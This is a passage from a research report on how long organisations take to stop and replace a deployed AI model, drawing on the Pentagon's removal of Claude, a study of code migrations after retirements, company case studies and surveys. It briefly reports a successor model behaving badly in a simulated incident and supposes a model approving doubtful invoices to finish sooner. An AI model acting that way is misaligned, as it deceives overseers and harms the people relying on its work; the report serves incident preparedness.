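The Pentagon's order also applied to its suppliers. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify them, and each supplier then had to certify by the 180-day deadline that it no longer used Anthropic's products on defence contracts. Some acted well before the deadline. Lockheed Martin said in the first week of March that it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Lockheed had reason to reassure its biggest customer, but its prediction agrees with the State Department's experience.

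Proving complete removal was harder than switching. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most suppliers would find it very difficult to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. They might not know, for instance, whether their software contained open-source code from Anthropic. Turner expected many requests for waivers.

Contractors also had to work out what the ban covered. Hegseth had announced that no military supplier could do any business with Anthropic, while Amodei said the formal notice applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. The question would be simpler for a misaligned model, since a company that found it unsafe in one department would have little reason to keep it in another.

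### How far the case applies to a misaligned model

The removal was probably slower than one for misalignment would be, partly because the order was in court for almost the whole period. Lin's injunction did not end the Pentagon's phase-out, because the department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which a different court was reviewing. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 27 August Lin ruled permanently against the measures in the first case but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. The appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Days later, the Pentagon said it had finished the phase-out.

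Staff could therefore hope for a reversal until very late. One federal agency's chief information officer told Reuters in March that the agency would go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Some contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The administration also sent mixed signals, and in early September Michael had to reaffirm the ban after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A finding of misalignment could also be disputed, especially by the provider, but few managers would delay removal in the hope of getting the model back unchanged.

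The war with Iran began the day after the order. Claude was in use there from the start, and Capital Brief reported that Maven still relied on it for targeting while defence technology companies were dropping it. Commanders had good reason not to change a working tool mid-campaign. Few companies face a comparable situation, though a hospital in an epidemic or a retailer in December might also postpone a change. Security approvals for classified networks caused further delay, but most organisations don't need them.

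The biggest difference from removing a misaligned model is that the Pentagon did not behave as if Claude were dangerous to run. Davies wrote that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, with potentially catastrophic risks to troops, yet the military used the model in combat for months afterwards. The appeals court was persuaded by the danger that Anthropic's restrictions might make a model shut down unexpectedly during an operation, which is a reason to find another supplier but not to switch the model off immediately. Seven months is therefore a poor estimate of how long an organisation would take to stop a model it feared, but better evidence of how long it takes to replace a deeply integrated one when the organisation refuses to interrupt its work.

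The case doesn't show how long clean-up would take, but the job could have been very large. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day with the help of AI and striking most of them. If Claude had contributed to all of those assessments and the Pentagon had found it misaligned, reviewing a single month would have meant rechecking about 30,000 potential targets, most of them already struck.

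## What software repositories show when a model is retired

The Pentagon is a single organisation with unusually slow security reviews. Thousands of other users have to replace a model whenever a provider retires one, and the software developers among them leave dated records of doing so. They keep their code in repositories, which store a project's files and record each change, called a commit, with its date and a short message explaining it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) uses these records to measure when open-source applications (programs whose code anyone can read) moved off retired models, and how much code their developers had to change.

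### How the study worked

Kim, a business researcher at Myongji University in Seoul, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for commits made between 2024 and September 2026. The searches combined the names of retired models and services with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 repositories. Kim then compared these with 46 entries in a list of official shutdowns by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and tried to keep only commits whose messages suggested that developers were leaving a model rather than adopting it. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models or services that the provider had already shut down.

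Keyword matching produces errors because a commit message may mention a retired model when somebody has only tidied a list of names. Two graduate researchers from Kim's group therefore independently read 300 matched commits, 50 from before and 50 from after each provider's shutdown date. They agreed closely on most questions and judged only 62% of the commits to be genuine migrations. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after, which made developers look more punctual than they were. Kim corrected for this by weighting each commit by the share of genuine migrations in its group, so a commit from a group that was one-quarter genuine counted as a quarter of a migration.

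### How late the changes came

After this correction, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of migrations after the provider had shut the model down (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%). The uncorrected share was 72%. The median matched commit came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement, but that median includes developers who acted early. Of the fixes made after the shutdown, 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months, so the median late fix took between one and three months.

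The stop time in these cases was zero, counted from the shutdown date, because the provider switched the model off for everyone and the developers had no copies to find or keys to revoke. The delays therefore measure how long developers took to restore their software, and this can take months even when the provider handles the whole shutdown.

However, the coders labelled only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to software in use. Another 45% were planned changes whose messages mentioned no breakage, and 14% tidied lists of models. Some of these applications may have been idle, and others may have stopped using the model earlier and only cleaned up their code afterwards. Since 82% of genuine migrations were late, the 40% figure suggests that about a third of all genuine migrations were repairs made after the shutdown. Kim gives no separate delay for repairs, but they were probably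 faster than the rest, since users complain when a product breaks. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, developers committed fixes at 25 times the weekly rate of the previous eight weeks.

Some developers did not know that anything had broken. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%), the application's code had hidden the failure by catching the error from the retired model and returning an apology, an empty result or demonstration data. One program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. Another project's AI analysis failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash. An organisation that cuts off a misaligned model could have the same problem, so staff should check what each application does when its requests fail.

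Experience shortened developers' delays but did not make them less common. In the 85 repositories Kim found that had gone through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time, and the same share were late afterwards. The median delay after shutdown fell from 45 days to 22. The sample is small, but the improvement is a reason to rehearse a removal.

### How much a longer notice helped

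Developers were late less often when they had more warning. Kim estimates that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models came after the shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice. The widest contrast is between Claude 3 Haiku, where 86% of matched commits were late after 60 days' notice, and OpenAI's Assistants API, where 13% were late after a year's notice.

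Kim calculated that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 reduced the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters across the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements. At that rate, doubling the notice would cut the odds by a little over 60%.

The effect of notice is less certain than these figures suggest. In the retirements Kim compared, Anthropic gave the short notices and OpenAI the long ones, so differences between their customers could explain part of the result. Much of the contrast also comes from the Assistants API alone. After four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, the late share ranged from 59% to 97%, hardly better than the 79% to 97% for four Anthropic models with about two months. Leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name, and Kim notes that this may have encouraged people to plan. A year's notice may well help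 a lot, but the study has only one clear example of it.

Kim left Google out of the main calculation because the company's list of retirements does not give announcement dates, although Google's log of changes to its Gemini service gives some. Google announced on 18 February 2026 that Gemini 2.0 Flash would shut down on 1 June, giving 103 days' notice. Kim found that developers made 23 to 29 commits a week replacing this model from February to July, with no rush around the shutdown. Developers may not have taken the date seriously because Google had moved it, or few of the projects may have depended on the model.

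### Current notice periods

The table lists the standard notice periods customers can expect before a planned retirement. Two of the services listed, Microsoft's Foundry and Amazon Bedrock, are cloud services that sell other companies' models. Microsoft's *model retirements* describes the Foundry terms, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* describes the terms for Bedrock models launched since 7 September 2026. The OpenAI terms come from Kim's summary.

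| Service | Usual notice | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months; three for specialised models; as little as two weeks for previews | They fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail |
| Google | An earliest date, published at release; at least two weeks for previews | They fail or go to a successor |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days; 30 for previews | They go to a successor on many deployments and fail on others |
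| AWS | Six months for most models; 45 days for others | They fail |

Actual notice periods have varied. Anthropic gave more than six months for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025. Google gave only 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, less than the two weeks in its own policy. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave about six months' notice before shutting down old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on 23 October 2026. This shutdown came after Kim had finished collecting data, so Kim's study does not show how developers responded to it.

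Microsoft also reserves the right to make an "emergency retirement" with shorter notice if a model has security or compliance problems, but does not say how short the notice could be. Of these policies, this provision and OpenAI's exception for safety and compliance come closest to a plan for a misaligned model.

Automatic replacement can restore service almost immediately. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google deprecated it and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o in March, it moved customers to GPT-5.1. But if a model were retired for misalignment, automatic replacement would give its work to a related model that the organisation might not have tested. Customers on Microsoft's standard service can turn off automatic upgrades, in which case their deployment stops working when the model is retired.

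Once a Bedrock model has entered its notice period, AWS may withdraw access from customers who have not used it for 15 days. A company that keeps an older model as a fallback could therefore find it unavailable in an emergency. It can reduce this risk by sending the model occasional requests and watching for retirement announcements.

Retirement notices don't always reach the right people or make clear what they have to do. Kim found several projects that learned of a retirement only when their requests failed, and points out that providers email whoever created the account, who may be a contractor. *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, records confusion over the email announcing the July and October shutdowns. The email listed an embedding model by mistake. It also listed "gpt-4-turbo", a short name that points to a dated version, but not the version itself, so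 one developer could not tell whether both would be shut down.

### How much code the developers changed

Most migrations were small. Kim searched the changed code for signs of agents, document retrieval or fine-tuning, and classed the 78% of applications that showed none as prompt-only. The figures for files and lines are medians.

| Kind of application | Commits | Files changed | Lines added | Made after shutdown |
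|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent or tools | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Document retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Fine-tuned applications needed the most new code because retraining done on the old base model does not carry over to a new one, but this group contained only 62 commits. Among the migrations the coders had confirmed as genuine, agents, retrieval systems and fine-tuned applications all needed changes to eight or nine files and 224 to 411 added lines. The gap between prompt-only applications and the other three types is therefore more certain than the order of those three.

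Writing the code cannot explain most of the delay. Adding six lines does not take 39 days, the more complicated applications were no more likely to be late, and 43% of the matched commits credited an AI coding assistant as co-author. Developers probably lost most of the time before they started, because they had not noticed the retirement or had other work to do. A company that has decided to remove a model can shorten that wait by telling developers to start. It would still need to allow time for testing, retraining and approval, which a count of added lines does not measure.

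Developers could also have made many of the changes smaller. In 94% of migrations they edited the program's source code, from which Kim infers that they had written the model's name directly into it. The other 6% changed only configuration or documentation files. In 26% of migrations the name appeared in at least three files, so a developer in a hurry could easily have missed one. Storing the name in a single setting would have reduced most of these migrations to a one-line change.

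Changing the model's name in the code was not always enough, because some replacement models rejected settings that the old model had accepted, such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. About 7.5% of commits mentioned changes to such settings. The problem has since grown for Claude users, because the version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 returns an error for any request that includes a temperature.

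Only 3% of migrations took place in applications that already had an abstraction layer, which is code, such as a gateway, that lets an application reach different models in the same way. Of those migrations, 70% were late, compared with 72% of migrations without a layer. Kim concludes that a layer makes the fix smaller but no more timely. The evidence for a smaller fix is weak, since the median migration added 20 lines with an existing layer and only 8 without. However, projects with a layer may be larger, and only 115 commits came from them.

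The date of a commit is also weak evidence of whether the new model did the job well. Only 4.5% of messages mentioned an evaluation suite or similar tests, and 11% of the code changes added a check. Restoring some applications therefore took longer than the delay Kim measured.

### Where the applications went

Most developers stayed with the provider that had retired their model. Of the 2,236 commits that named a replacement, about 70% moved to another model from the same provider, usually the successor that provider recommended. Another 16% added a second provider, and 8% switched providers. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave than the others.

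Some developers had threatened to leave OpenAI. In the thread about its shutdowns, one developer objected to losing fine-tuned models that had taken a lot of work. Another said they would rather move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models than fine-tune with OpenAI again. Kim's figures suggest that few people carry out such threats, probably because changing one model name for another is much easier.

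After a finding of misalignment, an organisation might have to rule out switching to a newer model from the same provider. Anthropic's simulations of the Mythos 5 incident showed that such a model can behave badly in the same situation, though less often. The organisation would then have to change provider, as happened in 8% of the commits, or about 180. Kim does not report how long these changes took or how much code they involved. Changing provider usually requires a new account, a different request format and new prompts, and a company may also need a contract and a security review. In this respect, Kim's delays probably understate how long it would take to replace a misaligned model.

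### Whether companies behave the same way

Other features of the study make its delays an overestimate for a business. Many open-source projects are hobbies, and nobody loses money if one stops working for a month. A company whose customer service depends on a model would notice within hours and pay someone to fix it. However, popular projects, which are more likely to have users waiting, were late about as often as others. After Kim excluded projects that mainly list models or connect to them, about 80% of migrations were late in every group, from repositories with no stars (GitHub's way for users to bookmark a project) to those with at least 100.

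The reported delays may also be too short. The study could not include projects that never replaced their model, because they produced no commit. It also missed developers who changed models without naming the old one in the commit message. For recent retirements, the slowest developers had not yet acted when Kim collected the data. Finally, Kim is the sole author, and both coders came from Kim's group. Kim reports how often the coders agreed and where the keyword rules failed, which makes the estimates more credible, but another team could still distinguish repairs from planned changes differently.

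Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of companies' private code. The nearest is *State of AI Engineering* by Datadog, which sells software for monitoring other software. The report draws on records of model use from more than a thousand Datadog customers. They were quick to try new models, with 17% using Claude Sonnet 4.6 within a month of its release, but slow to give up old ones. GPT-4o was still the most common model in the March 2026 records, almost two years after its launch and a month after OpenAI had removed it from ChatGPT.

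Unlike Kim's developers, these companies were not late, because GPT-4o was still available through the API. The records show that companies tend to keep a working model until they have a reason to change, so many will still be using old models when a forced removal begins. Datadog also found that more than 70% of its customers used at least three models. Those companies already have accounts and approvals for some alternatives, which should save time. But if they use each model for a different job, they would still have to adapt the prompts and test the replacement. Datadog's report acknowledges that its customers take more care over their software than most companies do, so others may be slower.

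Kim's method also misses office automations, because employees often build them in products that need no code. In a notice titled *OpenAI*, similar to its earlier one about Claude, Make said that workflows using either of two GPT models would stop running after 10 August 2026, and that customers could no longer choose those models in new workflows.

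## Tests of replacing one model with another

Kim's records show when developers switched models, but few show whether the new model did the job well. A replacement can answer every request and still break the application that uses it. For example, if a bank's software uses a model to extract a customer's address in a fixed format, the new model might put a friendly sentence before the address, leaving the software unable to read the output. It might also refuse questions about debt that the old model answered, or write three paragraphs where staff want one. In an agent, a new model might call the right tool but give the date in the wrong format, or call the tool twice. Two companies have described in detail how they found and fixed such problems.

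### Verint's question-answering service

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku as that model approached retirement. Verint used it in a service that helps call-centre staff answer questions while they talk to customers. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. The service's model receives a question and relevant documents, and must answer only from those documents. It must write its answer in XML, a format that labels each part of a text with tags, and set a flag when it cannot answer.

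Verint worked in six steps. It first drew up a shortlist of 11 models that had already passed its internal vetting for bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Second, it dropped any model that could not keep to the XML format, including two open models from OpenAI. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had similar trouble until the team added examples of correct output to its prompt.

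In the third step, the team counted how often each model declined to answer and compared its accuracy with the old model's. People could not mark every answer, so the team used another model as an automatic grader and corrected for its mistakes with Bayesian statistics, a method for updating a probability using evidence. Three people first marked a sample of answers by hand. On Verint's own test questions, the best grader passed 37 of the 40 answers that people had judged correct and 5 of the 14 they had judged wrong. Allowing for the small sample, the team estimated that the grader passed about 90% of correct answers (*t*) and 38% of wrong ones (*f*).

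The correction assumes that an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before grading. If *t* is the share of right answers that the grader passes and *f* is the share of wrong answers it passes, the probability that an answer is right is *t* / (*t* + *f*), or about 71%, after a pass and (1 − *t*) / (2 − *t* − *f*), or about 13%, after a fail. The grader passed 82% of Qwen3-32B's answers, but the corrected estimate is that 61% were right. The team repeated the calculation with many plausible values of *t* and *f* to get a range for the difference between two models. Assuming even odds probably makes the 61% too low, since people had judged about three quarters of the sample correct, but it has little effect on the differences between models.

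The fourth step removed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too slow, and three models that Verint could not confidently call more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku. The fifth checked style, including stock phrases such as "according to" the sources. Five models remained for the final step, which was to cover every region and type of input. The table shows each model's estimated gain in correct answers on Verint's own questions, and how many of four regions outside the United States it could serve.

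| Model | Gain over old model | Regions covered | Processes files | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8 points | 1 of 4 | Yes | High |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.8 points | 4 of 4 | No | Low |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1 points | 1 of 4 | No | Middle |
| Nova Pro | 5.6 points | 2 of 4 | Yes | High |
| Nova 2 Lite | 4.9 points | 1 of 4 | Yes | Middle |

The most accurate model could serve only one of the four regions. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work that involves files, so it now maintains two models instead of one. A company that had to stop using Claude 3 Haiku overnight would have faced the same gaps in coverage with less time to fill them.

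The old prompt worked surprisingly well with Nova 2 Lite. The team tried to improve it by hand, with an Amazon tool and with an automatic optimiser, but no version was clearly better on both sets of test questions. Those tests were small and entirely in English, although the service works in several languages. Casey and colleagues do not say how long the whole replacement took, but organisations can do the vetting, mark the answers by hand and prepare the grader before an emergency.

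### Tursio's two migrations

Tursio's search product, which turns questions in ordinary English into database queries, ran on GPT-4-32k from 2023 and had to move to another model when OpenAI retired that one. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the old model had passed all of Tursio's tests. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so when a user asked about a change "over time", it sorted results by date only if the prompt told it to. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added messages that the software could not read.

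The product makes an average of 33 model calls to answer one question. If each call failed independently 2% of the time, about half of all questions would involve at least one failure. Tursio's tests do not measure single calls, so the actual failure rate per call may have been much lower.

Tursio first moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but OpenAI then retired that model with three months' notice, so Tursio had to move again, to GPT-4.1. Its developers rewrote the prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. They also built a set of 110 questions from customers' real workloads, at three levels of difficulty. For each new model, they now run these questions, rewrite the prompts that fail and repeat until everything passes.

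The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say the structured method cuts this to a couple of weeks. Both are round figures reported by Tursio's own staff for moves between OpenAI models. The improvement is still believable, because writing good test questions required close knowledge of customers' data and Tursio had to do most of that work only once. An organisation with a similarly complicated application but no set of test questions should expect its first replacement to take closer to months than weeks.

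### Moving prompts between models

Controlled experiments have had mixed results, as did Verint, which could keep its prompt, and Tursio, which could not. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, searched for the best prompt for each of several models on a set of programming problems. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, solved 68.7% of the problems with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.5% with its own. GPT-5's score was only 2.4 percentage points lower with Llama's prompt than with its own.

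PromptBridge also presents a tool of the same name for converting prompts. The tool finds good prompts for both models on some practice tasks, has a third model describe how the two sets differ, and applies that description to prompts for new tasks. Converting GPT-4o prompts for o3, a stronger OpenAI model, raised the share of hard competition problems solved from 48.6% to 56.4%. Conversion was less reliable in a system of four cooperating agents. When Llama replaced only the planning agent's model, the system solved 87.2% of problems with the converted prompt and 92.1% with the unconverted one.

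Other experiments compared a prompt borrowed from another model with an ordinary prompt, rather than with the best possible one, and found smaller effects. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model improved another's play on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened it in 16. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed prompts lowered accuracy on a language-reasoning test by 1.4% on average. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an average gain of 1.3 points when a model used another model's prompt and 3.5 points when it used its own. So a borrowed prompt seldom does much harm on average, but it often loses some of the benefit of earlier tuning.

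In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that extract details such as colour and screen size from product listings at Amazon. The task description worked on every model, but the instructions about output format and the conventions of each provider's interface needed changing. They put the manual work at about 60 person-days for each new model, which looks like an estimate because the figure is identical for all five models. Their automated method needed two days of human oversight and finished in one to six days, excluding governance review and rollout.

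Adapting the prompt brought only a modest gain. On Nova Lite, the unchanged prompt scored 75.1% on a measure combining accuracy and completeness, compared with 76.5% for an automatically adapted prompt and 76.6% for an expert's. An organisation that has to replace a model urgently could therefore start with the old prompt, provided the output format works, and tune it later. This is riskier where small errors have serious consequences or, as at Tursio, where one answer depends on many calls to the model.

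### Losses that an average conceals

A replacement model with a better average score can still be worse at particular tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse if the newer model's success rate was at least 20 percentage points lower and chance could not explain the difference. They compared each pair of models on three kinds of question, and in the six comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions became reliably worse. The share may be smaller in ordinary work, because Xu and Wu chose difficult questions that the models sometimes got wrong.

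Xu and Wu found 457 reliable improvements and declines, none of which they could have established from one answer per model. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking tolerated small differences in format. A person reading the answers might notice no difference, but a program that needs an exact format would fail more often.

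Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with two GPT-5.6 models on 711 simulated office workflows, with five runs of each. Toloka, which sells AI evaluations, judged success by the final contents of the database. The newer models led on most public agent tests but scored 3.7 to 8.7 points lower than GPT-5.5 on these workflows. Toloka reviewed the workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and the newer models reliably failed, and found that two thirds involved a wrong value or a surplus action, such as a duplicate support ticket. It ran the models months apart, so it cannot rule out a hidden change in OpenAI's service. Even so, an organisation that checks only an agent's written report would miss such errors and have more to clean up.

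Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether warning signs such as low confidence and disagreement between the old and new models could predict which requests a new model would get wrong. The best sign varied with the task and the pair of models. They also proposed sending risky requests back to the old model, which is sensible in an ordinary upgrade but impossible if the old model has to be removed.

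Better tools can speed up the search for regressions. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes software that shows two models' answers side by side and explains how they differ. Twelve people experienced in writing prompts tested it. In 15-minute sessions, they found 165 errors with the tool and 86 with a spreadsheet. In a second exercise, they had 15 minutes to adapt a prompt from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3 8B. Those with the tool improved the new model's score by 25%, against 12% for those without it. The study supports comparing outputs systematically, but the models are now old and the exercises were short, so it gives little idea of how long a real migration takes.

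*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests in which one model took over from another partway through a conversation. Performance changed significantly in 22% of model pairings on one test and 25% on another, sometimes for the better. The new model sometimes stayed consistent with the old one's answers instead of checking the source text. After finding a model misaligned, staff should therefore restart its open conversations, and check any notes it left in an agent's memory before a new model reads them.

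### Embeddings and fine-tuned models

An organisation that replaces its embedding model, even with another version of the same model, has to process all its documents again. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) reports that this takes more than 10 hours on eight high-end processors for a collection of 138 million documents. OpenAI charges $0.02 or $0.13 per million tokens (pieces of words), depending on the embedding model, so a company with a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would pay $20 or $130. For most organisations, checking the new search results is more work than reprocessing the documents, which is quick and cheap.

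*Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes a small program that converts the new model's embedding of each question into the old model's form, so that the existing document index still works. According to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), this achieves 95% to 99% of the search quality of a full rebuild, but methods that reuse the old index only postpone the rebuild. The shortcut is a poor choice if the old model is suspect, because it keeps that model's document embeddings in use and relies on a program trained to imitate how that model would have represented each question.

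A new search method can also miss documents that the old one found. *RAGFlip* (2026) tested replacing a keyword search with three newer methods. The new methods missed the relevant passage for about 2% of the 6,484 questions where the old search had found one. Most of these misses did not make the answer worse, because the model had already been answering those questions wrongly. The answer got worse for at most 0.5% of the questions.

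Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. Many organisations use LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the base model unchanged. *Cross-LoRA* explains that these add-ons are closely tied to the structure of their base model, and offers a way to convert them for use with another without new training data. *Don't Start Over*, by Zhao, Gao and colleagues, addresses a similar problem with learned prompts, which are lists of numbers trained to suit one user. These prompts become obsolete when the base model changes.

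Converting the old model's fine-tuning to work with the new model could save an organisation from retraining, but it might also carry over the fault if the fine-tuning caused it. Retraining on the original examples is safer unless the misaligned model wrote some of them. Good measurements of how long retraining takes are hard to find. Kim's counts of added code leave out preparing the data, training the model and testing the result.

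### Testing whether the replacement is better aligned

Verint tested accuracy, refusals, style and speed, and Tursio tested whether its queries were correct. Neither company designed its tests to detect a model that pursues outcomes nobody intended. A model that approves doubtful invoices to finish sooner would pass an accuracy test in which nearly all the invoices were sound.

A newer model can also score worse on safety tests than the one it replaces. In OpenAI's published tests of how well its models handle difficult requests for harmful content, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.703 on gore, against 0.867 for the production model it replaced, and 0.806 on sexual content, against 0.857. Both falls were statistically significant. The larger GPT-5.5 also scored lower than its predecessor on hateful content, but OpenAI traced this to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.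 Harmful content is only one part of alignment, but the hateful content result shows why somebody has to read the answers behind a bad score before acting on it. Published scores may also be out of date. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Moving Target* that developers routinely carry the same trust score from one version of a model to the next without recording when they measured it.

To test for the behaviour that led to the removal, an organisation could start by replaying requests from its own logs, much as Anthropic reran its models from points in its incident records. Staff should also write variations in which the harmful choice is quicker or easier, and some in which the right action is to stop and ask. They need to decide what counts as acceptable before they see the answers.

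The number of runs matters because misaligned behaviour may be rare. If a replacement misbehaves in 1% of relevant cases, it has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 test runs without a failure. Testers need about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Comparing two candidates can take more. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that agents running on three different models kept to their rules between 93.8% and 97.1% of the time when under pressure. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take roughly 600 runs per model.

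Automatic grading is also less trustworthy for this purpose. Verint's correction assumes that the grader is equally accurate whichever model it marks. Casey and colleagues considered this reasonable because their grader had reference answers, and warned that a grader without them might need further checks. Questions about a model's motives or judgement rarely have reference answers, and a grader that shares the replacement's bias would pass its mistakes. People should therefore mark a sample from each candidate and, for agents, check the resulting records as Toloka did. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each of 300 runs, the marking takes 25 hours, or three to four working days, plus the time to write the scenarios.

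## Surveys of companies about changing models

Verint and Tursio are only two companies, and both chose to write about their migrations. Surveys cover hundreds of companies in much less detail. Respondents who had already changed a model generally described a harder job than other respondents predicted.

### Companies that had changed a model

VentureBeat, a technology news site, regularly surveys people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In October 2026, it asked whether their company had replaced the model in a production AI system during the previous year while keeping the application around it. A production system is one in real use, such as a support assistant that customers depend on. Marshall (2026) reports in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* that 47% said yes.

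Among those who said yes, 70% reported that the swap needed at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, including 36% who needed more than a month. Only 13% described it as almost no effort, close to changing a setting. The typical swap therefore took between a few weeks and a month of work. Earlier in the year, VentureBeat had called models relatively easy to swap, "at least in theory".

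Of those who had swapped models, 55% said the new one performed as well as the old one or better. The other 45% said either that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the original model. Marshall combines these two answers, but a company that had found its old model misaligned could not go back to it. It would have to rely on its fallback or accept a worse replacement until its developers had fixed the application.

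These percentages probably come from fewer than a hundred companies that had swapped a model. The August edition of the same survey had 169 qualifying respondents, according to Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026). If the October sample was about as large, about 80 respondents had made a swap, and the 70% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Respondents also chose to take part, and in August they came disproportionately from mid-sized firms outside the technology industry. The mix of respondents changes from month to month, which may be why the most popular agent platform was Anthropic's in June, Microsoft's in July and OpenAI's in August. The 45% figure had not changed significantly since September, but a survey this small could detect only a large change.

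The question's wording leaves out some of the hardest cases. A company that had to rebuild or abandon its application would answer no, because it had not kept the application in place. A company whose agents run on the provider's own platform might also answer no, if leaving the model meant leaving the platform. This could affect many companies. In the August survey, 75 respondents used OpenAI's tools for building agents, and 52 of them called those tools their main platform for coordinating agents.

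Marshall's interviews suggest some of what companies had to rework in their applications, which VentureBeat did not ask about. Ren Zhang, who runs AI products at PayPal, said the company had changed the model in an application "many times". PayPal later cut back on fine-tuning, partly because each new model had to be fine-tuned again. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, said that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and a new model may act differently. Kus expects the harness to affect results more than the choice among today's best models, so Box tests models and harnesses together. A company that replaces a misaligned model may therefore have to adjust its harness before it can judge the new model fairly.

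Companies that use a gateway still need to do this testing. Tetrate sells one that can choose a model for each request automatically, but its co-founder Varun Talwar told a VentureBeat conference that it was not yet "fully there" at matching models to tasks. He said customers try the feature with one team first, and make it the default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

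### Engineering work and elapsed time

A few weeks of engineering work can take more or less than a few weeks on the calendar. Four weeks of work for one engineer might take four engineers little more than a week, if they can divide it. An engineer who can spare only one day a week would need 20 weeks. Some of VentureBeat's respondents may have added up everyone's hours, while others may have reported how long the project lasted. The question covered engineering, so the answers may leave out time spent on contracts, security reviews and retraining staff.

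Most of these swaps were probably not emergencies. VentureBeat did not ask why companies had changed models, but Marshall mentions lower prices as one reason, and retirements must have forced some changes. Unlike a company that has found its model misaligned, a company that wants a cheaper one can leave the old model running until the new one is ready, and its engineers can work on the change between other projects. Sudhanshu Bist, an engineering executive at the freelance marketplace Upwork, would "probably stick to the existing model" in a production system.

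An emergency would probably make the change faster, because managers would move people onto the job and accept a less polished result. It would not reduce the amount of work much, and could add to it, because engineers would have to write tests for the behaviour that caused the removal and could no longer compare the two models by sending live requests to both.

### Predictions and experience

In early 2026 Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, surveyed 542 executives and other decision-makers at US organisations that pay for AI services. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt* (Flanigan, 2026) reports that 89% believed they could switch AI vendors within four weeks, including 41% who expected to need two to five business days and 13% who expected to need a single day.

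Two thirds of respondents had already tried to move between AI platforms. Of these, 42% said the move went smoothly, and 58% said it failed or took significantly more effort than expected. Such moves are closer to what removing a misaligned model might involve than the swaps VentureBeat reported, which could include an upgrade to the same provider's next model.

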